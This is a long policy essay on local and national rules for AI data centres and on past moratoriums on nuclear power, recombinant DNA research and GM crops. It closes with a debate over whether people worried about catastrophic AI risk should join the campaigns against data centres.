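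Some costs are also hard to trace to one customer, and a minimum-payment clause between one data centre and one utility doesn't settle how to divide them. The grid operator PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement in its latest auction for future generating capacity, largely because of data centres, and proposed a special purchase to fill the gap. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that the average price could be as high as $555 per megawatt per day, with contracts of up to 15 years. If PJM bought the full amount at that price, the bill would be about $1.4 billion a year. FERC suspended the purchase until February 2027, partly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost between local utility areas.

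Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM left open who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). All six regional grid operators that received such orders have since proposed rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that they use similar tools, including deposits and contracts to recover costs, but differ on how much a large customer pays and when the operator can cut its power.

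BAAJA also makes some of the other complaints harder to pursue. It shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and reduces courts' power to block construction, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice objects that the bill exempts some pipeline expansions from federal environmental review (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*). Developers can meet the new electricity rules by building their own power supply, which may protect some households from higher bills but leave them living near a gas turbine.

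### Water, noise and exhaust

A water rule works best if it limits how much a site can take in a single day, because use usually peaks on hot days, when supplies are often low. The developer can then choose how to comply, such as by using air cooling, recirculating water in a closed loop or paying for treated wastewater. A town that runs its own water system can check compliance with a meter, and its contract with the site can require lower use during a drought. If the developer drills its own wells, the state may have to set the limit instead.

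Noise limits need more care because decibels can't be added the way gallons can. Two identical machines side by side are only 3 decibels louder than one, and over open ground the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a town sets a limit of 50 decibels at the property line and the first building produces 49 there, adding an identical building at the same distance raises the total to 52 and breaks the limit. A town should require a noise forecast for the completed site and measure the noise after each phase, at night and with the cooling fans at full speed.

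These remedies can work against each other. An air-cooled site saves water, but its fans may be louder. A council that sets the water and noise limits together can require a design that meets both.

State air permits are the main control on exhaust. They can require pollution controls on turbines and limit the hours backup generators run. A local government can also use zoning to require a minimum distance between generators and homes, or to stop a site from using generators as its everyday power supply.

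### Secrecy, tax breaks and promises

A disclosure rule can treat an application as incomplete until the developer states the site's peak power, maximum daily water use, cooling method, generators and requested tax breaks. The council then publishes this information some weeks before it votes. Developers can reasonably keep a company's name secret while they buy land, because sellers might raise their prices, but that doesn't justify hiding the site's water use from the people who share the supply.

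Disclosure has to continue after a site opens, or nobody can check the forecasts. Brookings reports that a community organisation in Memphis began its own monitoring of pollution from the SpaceXAI site. BAAJA's September text requires data centres to report their electricity demand, which should help grid planners but won't give towns information about their water.

Ending a sales-tax exemption is simple and can save a state a lot of money. At a tax rate of 6%, an exemption on $1 billion of servers costs the state $60 million, and the company may claim the exemption again when it replaces the servers a few years later. But a state that ends its exemption can lose projects to neighbours that keep theirs. Opponents of data centres may welcome that, but a county that expected property tax from one of those projects would lose the revenue.

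A community agreement is a contract in which the developer promises money, jobs or limits on nuisance in return for local support. It needs specific amounts and dates, a penalty for missing them, and a clause that binds any later owner. In Southall, west London, a developer agreed to provide £750,000 towards a plan for the local economy and tens of millions more for training, education and infrastructure. The contract is legally binding, but it is between the developer and the planning authority, not residents. One freight company had to leave the site to make way for the data centre, and its owner says he has lost one side of the business. In Computer Weekly's *Datacentre developers tout benefits to local communities, but do they deliver?*, IT consultant John Booth says such deals can be seen as a "bribe". An agreement is fairer when it adds to limits on noise and pollution rather than replacing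 them, because the neighbours with the worst nuisance may get little of the money.

### Britain's bargain and AI Now's menu

In October 2026 the UK government combined several of these rules in its Data Centre Covenant. It says Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its existing data centres. The covenant sets five tests, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) describes. Data centres should:

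- pay for the energy costs they create;
- agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, in the case of strategic sites;
- use energy and water efficiently, with total power no more than 1.3 times what the computers use;
- create good jobs that last beyond construction;
- provide secure computing for critical services.

The government encourages most developers to meet the tests, but requires this only of "strategic" data centres that want its help, which includes priority for grid connections and, in exceptional cases, temporary generators on site. That help could be valuable. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) says Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the developer heard that it might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s. But the government hasn't yet defined "strategic", and a developer that already has a grid connection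 has little to lose by ignoring the tests. Walter Kulvik, a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant*, says most developers already work on similar principles and doubts that the covenant will change much for the bigger ones.

Residents would also lose some of their power to block projects. A draft national planning policy includes a "presumption of consent" for the large projects it covers, so remaining local harms would rarely justify a refusal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) predicts that developers will find this presumption attractive if data centres become more contentious locally.

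The AI Now Institute's toolkit is for American campaigners and officials who want to stop, slow or restrict data centres. It covers 11 subjects, including water, noise, ratepayer protection and transparency, and labels examples of existing or proposed policies as very strong, strong or weak. Where no strong example existed, AI Now consulted experts and community advocates to choose a target.

The two documents overlap on energy costs, water and local benefits, but AI Now openly presents its issue-specific rules as a way to restrict development as well as to limit its effects. A water limit, for example, can reduce a data centre's water use or, if strict enough, prevent the centre from being built. A town that wants a well-run data centre should therefore use AI Now's grades to judge how strict a measure is, and check separately whether a developer could meet it. The British tests risk being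 too lenient, because a government that wants 6 GW quickly has a reason to accept vague promises.

### When the complaint is about AI itself

Tariffs and noise limits don't affect what an AI model can do, but some states have started to regulate the companies that develop the models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on developers, wherever their data centres are.

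Ohio's 25 MW caps would permit a data centre that could train a model large enough to fall under New York's law. A site under the caps could hold about 12,500 to 16,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site could reach 10^26 operations in six to eight months. The caps would also prohibit a 100 MW site that only runs finished models, even if nobody considered those models dangerous.

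Local officials can't ensure that a data centre won't train AI models by inspecting it, because the owner can switch its servers from answering users to training after the inspectors leave. A company can also copy a trained model to data centres in other states. But a law regulating AI developers applies to a company's safety plans and incidents wherever its computers are.

The RAISE Act is still mostly a disclosure law. A company doesn't need the state's permission to train or release a model, so people who want the government to stop dangerous models will find the law too weak. A stricter law on developers, unlike a stricter zoning rule, could give regulators the power to block a model.

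### The argument for pausing first

Supporters of moratoriums reply that targeted rules arrive late, that companies lobby to weaken them and that a town can't easily check whether anyone obeys them. A pause takes effect at once and gives developers a reason to negotiate.

They are partly right about timing. A data centre that starts construction in early 2027 could open in 2028, before FERC has to finish its rules on transmission charges. The new law's protection for other customers should apply to that site, but not to sites that connected before it.

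The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Google and Microsoft supported a bill that would have left the decision to state regulators, as a campaigner would expect. Yet Congress enacted a mandatory version about two months after that bill failed, without a national moratorium, though the threat of local moratoriums may have helped. Legal 500 advises developers that a separate customer class could benefit them, because it lets regulators show that data centres cover their own costs in places where anger about electricity bills has led to proposed moratoriums.

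A town can verify compliance with some rules by reading a water meter or hiring someone to measure noise, and it can make the developer pay for both. But it can't realistically audit how a utility divided the cost of a substation among its customers. A local pause doesn't change that, so the state has to do the audit.

Several pauses have produced permanent rules, of uneven quality. Nashville's rules are the best American example, though they are too new to judge by their effects. The size cap that replaced Groton's moratorium is clear, but it excludes any data centre over the limit, even a quiet and efficient one.

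Singapore's efficiency standard and Ireland's requirement that new data centres provide generation or storage match the complaints most closely. In both countries the authorities controlled the scarce resource and could attach conditions to its release. The rules took more than two years in Singapore and about four in Ireland, much longer than most American moratoriums last.

New York's pause lasts a year at most, and the state's environmental agency only has to identify possible rules, not adopt them. If the agency has only listed possible rules when the pause ends in July 2027, developers will be able to apply for permits under the old ones.

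## What happened when movements demanded limits on earlier technologies?

Other governments had halted a technology under public pressure and left the permanent rules for later before New York did. In 1976 California's legislature blocked new nuclear plants, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain gene-splicing experiments. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops. Enough time has passed to judge all three halts by their results, and scholars have proposed several theories of how public pressure affects rules.

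### Attention, alarm and overreaction

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Culpepper (2011) argues that companies usually get the rules they want when voters aren't paying attention. The evidence comes mainly from rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Legislators gain few votes by mastering a subject like that, so most defer to managers who already understand it. The managers' lobbyists also have the staff to follow every clause. Culpepper thinks these advantages matter more than campaign donations. They shrink when the public starts to care, because legislators can then win votes by opposing business.

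Morgan and Ibsen, in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, introduce research showing that people create the attention a subject gets, so campaigners can draw attention to a dull subject. That attention can also fade. A movement might win a moratorium in front of a full council chamber and then lose interest while lobbyists help write the electricity tariff. Culpepper's theory predicts who will influence a rule, but not whether the rule will be good.

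Kuran and Sunstein (1999) give a less flattering account of public pressure in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They start from the psychological finding that people judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. Each time someone repeats a warning, the danger comes to mind more easily, so more people believe the warning and repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein describe this cycle continuing because some people take their neighbours' alarm as evidence of danger, while others hide their doubts to stay on good terms.

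Suppose a resident tells a town meeting that a data centre will dry up the wells. A second resident assumes that the first has looked into it and repeats the claim. A third has read the water permit and disagrees, but says nothing because people might think she works for the developer. The council hears two warnings and no objections, the local paper reports them, and twenty people give the same warning at the next meeting. The council is now under much more pressure to act, even though the evidence has not improved.

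True warnings spread this way too, so a cascade doesn't show that a fear is false. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. To prevent the harmful ones, they propose shielding civil servants from mass demands and giving the public an accessible database of scientific information. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) reply in *Fear of Democracy* that disputes over risk are partly disputes over values, and that expert cost-benefit calculations tend to hide those values. They would rather find procedures that make popular control of risk rational.

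Neither theory includes a test for when a rule goes too far. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines overreaction as a policy that imposes real or perceived social costs without benefits that make up for them. By this definition, a strict rule against a serious danger isn't an overreaction, though even a mild rule can be one if the danger is trivial. Because perceived costs count, reasonable people can disagree about whether a policy is an overreaction.

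Applying the definition means comparing what a community loses under a rule with everything the rule protects it against. If a county gives up millions in tax revenue to stop a data centre that would use as much water as 250 households, it has probably overreacted to the water problem, but it may not have if the site would also have kept the neighbours awake. It also matters whether officials had the facts right. Maor's earlier article, *Policy overreaction* (2012), separates responses based on an overestimate from those based on accurate information, because a government can understand a problem correctly and still do too much about it.

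Some policy overreactions are deliberate. Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, finds that leaders mostly choose them when they are vulnerable to voters. A governor who orders a halt to data centres shortly before an election may know that it will do little about electricity bills.

### California ties nuclear power to its waste

On 8 June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have put two conditions on nuclear power. The measure required operators to be liable for the full cost of an accident, although federal law capped liability at $560 million. It also required the legislature to find, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored with no reasonable chance of harmful leaks.

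The penalties for missing these conditions applied to existing plants as well as new ones. If the cap on liability remained after a year, existing plants would have to run at no more than 60% of capacity. After five years without the legislature's approval, they would lose another 10% a year. If nobody met the conditions, nuclear power in California would end by June 1987, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976).

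Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills. One blocked new plants until the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing used fuel. Another blocked them until there was a demonstrated way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already running or substantially built were exempt.

Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Environmental Law Reporter suggests that the new laws may have persuaded undecided voters that they didn't need the harsher measure. Money may have mattered too, since the industry had $7 million to spend and supporters had $1 million. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that fought the measure, concludes in *California's Proposition 15* that voters found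 it too drastic, partly because it threatened existing plants. That can't be the whole explanation, because voters in Oregon and Colorado rejected similar measures that exempted existing plants that November.

Culpepper's theory only partly fits this case. The industry won easily when public attention was greatest, which he wouldn't expect. But it still faced a law against new plants, which the legislature probably wouldn't have passed that week without the threat of Proposition 15. Governor Hochul made a similar substitution when she narrowed New York's data centre bill, although her order expires after a year and California's laws had no end date.

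The laws survived a court challenge from utilities, which argued that a state couldn't block reactors over waste because federal law reserves control of radiation hazards to the federal government. In 1983 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the waste condition, because California could treat unsolved waste disposal as a financial risk to its electricity customers. Cities that limit data centres by their megawatts face a comparable legal problem.

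Half a century later, the waste condition is still unmet. The exempt reactors at San Onofre and Diablo Canyon opened in the 1980s, and no developer has built a new plant since. The state is now reconsidering, mostly because it wants all its electricity to come from clean sources by 2045 (Penn, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, 2026). Assemblymember Lisa Calderon proposed exempting reactors with a federal design licence, but her bill was reduced to a study of the subject days before a committee hearing (Davis Vanguard, *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed legislation for the study in September (Newsroom America, 2026).

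Whether California overreacted depends partly on how many reactors utilities would have built there without the law. The state may have missed only a few, because American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The bill's opponents point out that San Onofre and Humboldt Bay still store tons of radioactive waste on site, and that the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $32 billion. Legislators in 1976 weren't weighing climate change, but anyone who thinks it is the greater danger will count each missing reactor as a loss.

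The law's worst flaw was that utilities couldn't meet its condition themselves. A utility could build a safer reactor, but only the federal government could settle where the waste would go, and it had no particular reason to hurry for California's sake. New Jersey had a similar waste rule from the 1970s. It recently passed a law ending that rule under Governor Sherrill, who wanted more electricity to lower prices, according to Fox 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. The waste problem remained, but the legislature no longer considered it reason enough to block reactors.

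### Cambridge asks its residents to judge

In the early 1970s, scientists developed techniques for making recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different sources. Many of the biologists who used them were worried enough to voluntarily postpone some experiments in 1974. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar, California, to work out how to continue safely. Their discussions led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. The guidelines graded laboratories by how well they contained organisms, from P1, the least strict, to P4, the strictest.

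When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, it announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section. The notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells and viruses but did not mention recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people came. This was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense until 8 June 1976, when the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

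Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called hearings. According to Cambridge Day (2026), he warned that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". A residents' committee wrote that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion, because death might be slower. Even the scientists' caution added to the alarm. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped regulate the industry, recalls that people saw the researchers' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt.

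This looks like a textbook availability cascade, with Vellucci as what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability entrepreneur, an activist who tries to start one. But it didn't lead to a hasty rule. *From Controversy to Cure* reports that Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium and the council gave him three months. The council voted 5–4 for a "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by left-wing scientists critical of the research. Lower-risk work could continue. The council later extended the halt by three months.

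The council also set up a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents to serve on it, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who was sympathetic to the critics, was also a member. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he thought it would split into camps, with both sides trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because scientists disagreed about the danger and most had already made up their minds.

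Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants, ask the universities for laboratory plans and question their safety committees. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci had wanted a ban but voted for the ordinance with everyone else, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

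On 7 February 1977, the council voted 9–0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which adopted the federal guidelines and added requirements to them. Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff and put a community representative on its safety committee. P3 experiments had to use specially weakened host organisms, and laboratories had to try to detect whether those organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines. The city banned only experiments more hazardous than P3. A permanent city committee could visit laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

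The ordinance could also change with the science. It followed the NIH guidelines as they were amended, and the committee could recommend changes to the city's own conditions. Under later amendments to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), a change to the federal definitions takes effect if the city's health commissioner doesn't act on it within sixty days.

Cambridge's rules hindered scientists at first. The biologist David Baltimore complained that the city prohibited research that the NIH allowed, and some Harvard researchers had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. But in 1980 the young company Biogen chose Cambridge for its first American laboratory, partly because the dispute there was over and neighbouring cities were still unpredictable. When Biogen discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, it worked with officials to restore them.

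In negotiations over the revised DNA regulations, the company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It rejected an annual review of its permit because it didn't want to spend millions on a building that the city could close the next year. Cambridge agreed to an annual inspection instead. The council approved the revision 8–1 in 1981 and made companies share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

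Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried the neighbouring cities first. Somerville had no ordinance, and when the company proposed a laboratory there, 200 residents came to a meeting and the city wouldn't issue a permit. Boston had no rules either, and the company opened a laboratory there only after another neighbourhood campaign. It moved to Cambridge in 1982, partly because the Boston site had no room for manufacturing. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) likewise argues that Cambridge's strict ordinance helped to anchor the industry. Scheffler explains in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that construction lenders care about permits and sewers ten years ahead, and that local rules gave them some certainty.

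The ordinance was only part of the reason biotechnology grew in Cambridge. Biogen's scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, which gave the company a strong reason to stay nearby. California's biotechnology companies also had famous universities nearby, but Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation in places like Berkeley. Still, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research there or anywhere else.

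George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, says that people worried almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The board had addressed the risks that the public feared at the time.

### Europe stops approving crops

Genetically modified soya from the United States reached European ports in late 1996, a few months after British ministers admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had spent years saying the beef was safe. When they said the same about the new crops, many people didn't believe them, and environmental and consumer groups demanded labels, tighter tests or a ban.

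The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified organisms after October 1998, though it never passed a moratorium. Under its 1990 law on releasing these organisms, a company applied in one country, and if other countries objected, the member states voted. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules to label modified products and trace them through the food supply. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission, which runs the EU's administration, had legal ways to approve applications anyway but mostly did not use them.

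The pause was therefore meant to last until new rules were in place, with no deadline. The EU adopted these rules in stages. A 2001 directive required monitoring of genetically modified organisms after approval and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 required producers to keep records of modified ingredients and to label food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient was modified. The new European Food Safety Authority would assess the risks. In May 2004 the Commission ended the pause by approving imports of a modified sweetcorn for food.

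The ministers who had blocked approvals also voted on the new laws, so opponents had more power over the drafting than their counterparts in Cambridge. The opponents got most of what they asked for, but many governments still voted against new crops after favourable safety assessments. When ministers couldn't agree, the Commission approved many products for import. Approval to grow modified crops was harder to get, and only one, an insect-resistant maize from 1998, has lasted as a commercial crop in the EU, where almost all of it is grown in Spain. In 2015 the EU let members ban cultivation without proving a safety risk, and 17 of the 28 soon did so across their whole territory.

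Meanwhile, Europe's farm animals ate large amounts of genetically modified soya grown in North and South America. The restrictions moved most of the growing abroad but didn't stop Europeans from using the crop, much as Singapore's pause moved data centres to Johor.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the pause at the World Trade Organization. In 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the pause had caused "undue delay", but it didn't decide whether the crops were safe. The European Commission's *A Decade of EU-funded GMO Research* (2010), a review of more than 130 projects, concluded that genetic modification wasn't in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding.

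Of the three cases, this one is closest to overreaction in Maor's sense, mainly because of what followed the pause. The labels let shoppers choose, which was a real benefit whatever the risk. The benefit of blocking individual crops after the risk assessments that opponents had demanded is much harder to find. People who object to seed patents or industrial farming would disagree, but a safety assessment could never have settled those objections.

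### Tasks, drafters and exits

| | California | Cambridge | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task for the pause | Only a study of underground reactors | Decide whether P3 research endangered residents | Write rules on labelling and tracing |
| Deadline | None | Three months, extended to six | None |
| Opponents' part in drafting | Indirect, through the threat of a stricter vote | At least one sympathiser on the review board; critics testified | Opposing governments voted on the new laws |
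| Could anyone meet the exit condition? | Only the federal government, which hasn't | Yes, the city could | Yes, but opposition continued |
| Long-run effect | No new nuclear plants | A lasting ordinance and a large industry | Imports grew, but cultivation almost stopped |

The deadline in Cambridge helped even though the city missed it, because the council had to vote again to extend the halt and couldn't just forget it. California's legislature never had to vote again, and its inaction kept new plants out for fifty years.

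Letting opponents help draft the rules worked when they had influence but no veto. Krimsky could question witnesses and argue with the other members, but he couldn't stop the board from reaching a conclusion. The five European governments could block all approvals until the law satisfied them, and afterwards they and others could still vote against each crop. Biogen had rejected that kind of arrangement when it turned down annual permit reviews.

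The condition for lifting each halt mattered most. Cambridge asked its board a question it could answer with evidence in a few months, while California required a different government to achieve something first. The conditions in the federal data centre moratorium bill are closer to California's. Congress could repeal that halt, but California's legislature has had the same power since 1976 and has so far only ordered a study.

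### Where data centres differ

All three earlier halts involved few decisions. California had a few proposed reactors, Cambridge had two universities, and the EU had one approval system. Data centres are far more numerous, and hundreds of American towns and counties decide on them separately. Most of these places couldn't find residents with 100 hours to spare for a review board, or nearby universities to supply expert witnesses. A state could run one such review and let its towns use the findings.

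Data centres are also easier to move than most of the earlier projects. Harvard couldn't leave Cambridge and Biogen wanted to stay nearby, so both had reason to negotiate. A data centre developer needs land and electricity, which many places have, so developers will probably behave more like Genentech, which chose South San Francisco. A town that wants to copy Cambridge has less bargaining power unless its site has something scarce, such as a large grid connection.

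The third difference is that a data centre has many uses. The EU could assess a particular maize plant, and the Cambridge board could examine how a laboratory contained bacteria. But inspecting a data centre reveals little about the dangers of the AI it runs, because the owner can change what the computers do. A review board could answer questions about noise, water and electricity bills more easily than the Cambridge board could answer questions about bacteria, because experts can measure those effects at existing data centres. Asking a board whether advanced AI is safe would be more like asking California's utilities to solve waste disposal, which they could not do themselves.

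The complaints also came in a different order. Cambridge's residents first feared the research itself. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) describes recent disputes over new laboratories there as entirely about nuisance and housing, because residents feel the process protects them. Data centre opponents mostly began by objecting to nuisances. Good local rules may settle those objections without reducing fear of AI, since no town has a committee that can reassure people about AI.

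### When pressure made the rules better

Public pressure did the most good in Cambridge, where it forced a few insiders to involve the public in a decision they were about to make alone. Without that pressure, Harvard would have built its laboratory after a meeting that hardly anyone attended. Residents who discover secret talks between officials and a data centre developer are in much the same position, and pressure can get them information that polite requests don't.

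The level of public alarm did not reliably predict the quality of the rule. Cambridge had some of the wildest claims of the three cases but got the best-designed ordinance. This counts against the idea that officials must be shielded from an excited public. Sullivan filled the board with members of that public, but protected its deliberations by giving it time and a specific question. His board comes close to the kind of procedure Kahan and colleagues sought.

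Pressure made the rules worse when officials used a condition to avoid a decision. California's legislators could tell worried voters that they had acted and the industry that they had banned nothing, without anyone having to decide whether the state wanted nuclear power. In Europe, the decision came up again with every application, and ministers could please voters at home by opposing a crop while leaving the Commission to approve it.

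Three famous cases can't establish a general law, and Cambridge was unusually lucky. The hazard its residents feared turned out to be small, so the board that allowed the research looks wise. If a dangerous organism had escaped in 1978, the same careful procedure would now be an example of experts talking ordinary people out of a justified fear.

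## Should people worried about catastrophic AI risk back data centre restrictions?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join the movement against data centres. It demands something close to what many of them want, but mostly for different reasons. Safety advocates fear that advanced AI could help someone build a weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or escape human control, while most opponents of data centres talk about water, noise and electricity bills. In Cambridge, by contrast, frightened residents and cautious scientists were worried about the same research.

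### The case for joining

There are few safety advocates. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A month earlier, more than 300 people had come to a council meeting in New Brunswick about one small data centre.

Transformer argues that safety advocates have relied too much on experts, donors and private meetings with officials. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) last among its concerns about AI, so a politician gains few votes by acting on that concern alone. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He traces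 all of these issues to a few investors and executives gaining enormous power without accountability. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks it will ignore safety advocates unless they have allies who can bring votes.

The quieter approach has had some bad defeats. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, would have required safety plans and outside audits. AI companies still fought it hard, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models without a mass movement behind them, so some advocates went too far when they concluded that moderation had gained them nothing. But both laws are milder than many advocates think the danger requires.

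The movement has also made a pause easier to imagine. Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at first. By March 2026, Sanders had introduced his bill and about a dozen states were considering pauses. If a government can stop construction until it has rules on noise and electricity, it is easier to argue that it can stop the training of new models until it has rules on safety.

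Supporters also hope that local campaigns will grow into a national halt. A one-year pause in a single state probably delays AI by hours or days, but the effect of a long national halt would compound. If AI companies' compute would otherwise double every year, after one year a complete halt would leave them with half the compute they would have had, and after two years a quarter, ignoring any gains from installing better chips in existing buildings. A halt would have this effect only if the companies couldn't build abroad, which is why these supporters care so much about the export ban in the Sanders bill.

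One reader replied to Nat Purser's critical essay in Asterisk that the bill was the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass. She still objected that it would use America's lead in chips to export labour and environmental rules. The reply was that AI safety comes first in the sponsors' summary of what other countries would need. But the order has no legal effect, since a country would have to meet the labour and environmental conditions as well.

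Finally, some supporters think safety advocates harm themselves by correcting people about data centres. A resident who hears that the water figures are wrong may conclude that educated people are once again calling the public stupid. The correction can also seem to dismiss the resident's broader complaint, that powerful companies are building near people's homes under very few rules. These supporters want advocates to be honest about water, but to acknowledge the broader complaint before arguing about the numbers.

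### The case against

The most direct objection to backing restrictions is that chips kept out of American towns will go somewhere worse. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* disagrees with Masley about opponents' motives and says their hostility is largely about AI, technology companies and big money. If so, many opponents are already close to being allies of safety advocates. But the essay still argues that safety advocates who support the movement are making a mistake even by their own standards, because construction would shift to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

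Masley worries that voters would now see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of the industry to prevent catastrophes. Once a politician has backed a moratorium, the public will see them as having acted on AI, and a second law to regulate frontier models may look unnecessary. If the moratorium barely slows AI, scarce public attention will have gone to a symbolic measure.

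Masley also thinks that false claims about data centres would damage safety advocates' credibility, such as the claim that data centres have raised household electricity bills by 267%. He says that figure was for the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. Safety advocates already ask people to believe something extraordinary about the future. If they repeat a number they know is wrong, sensible listeners will wonder whether their claims about extinction are just as careless.

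Masley compares the situation to the 1930s, when someone who heard about the discovery of the neutron might have foreseen nuclear weapons without knowing how countries would behave once they had them. That person would have needed other people's honest disagreement to work out what to do. Tricks would have won supporters, but they would also have encouraged everyone else to use tricks, and divided people into camps that couldn't adjust when the facts changed. Masley gave a small example of this honesty when he retracted a claim about a survey. He had cited it as evidence that support for data centres jumped by 31 points when people learned that a site would recycle its water, but a reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who became more supportive, not the rise in the share who supported data centres.

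This argument is strong against repeating false claims but much weaker against working with people who believe them. A safety advocate can support a noise limit or a disclosure rule without saying anything untrue. Masley himself wants safety advocates to build bridges to opponents, and says he knows of no safety group that spreads the bad statistics.

He also worries that environmental claims reinforce a belief that AI is wasteful and useless, which discourages people from trying the models and seeing how capable they have become. That probably happens to some people. But the Annenberg surveys found that frequent users of AI were just as opposed to a local data centre as people who never used it, so plenty of opponents must have seen what the models can do.

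### Would safety advocates control what they joined?

In 2025, before Sanders proposed his bill, Anton Leicht made a broader case against popular campaigning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that members of a movement commit to a few specific demands, and that changing those demands later feels like betrayal. Safety advocates need to change theirs often because the technology changes. He gives a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a training threshold of about 10^25 operations as examples of demands that would already be unworkable.

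Later events support him on this point. The superintelligence bill that Sanders introduced in September 2026 uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. Several Kansas petitions would fix limits in megawatts for ten years, although each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power.

A movement also needs victories it can see. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits as the numbers changed. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction, so a movement that wants both to reduce that risk and to stop data centres will be tempted to judge its success by cancelled projects, even if the chips are installed in the next county instead.

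Leicht also fears that politicians will discount public support if safety groups appear to have manufactured it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip out a proposal that would have blocked state laws on AI. He thinks public opposition to the proposal influenced senators because it looked spontaneous. This objection applies less to data centres, since residents had started organising without help from safety groups. But outside money can still make a local campaign look bought, even if it arrives after the campaign has started, and critics already accuse environmental funders of buying campaigns.

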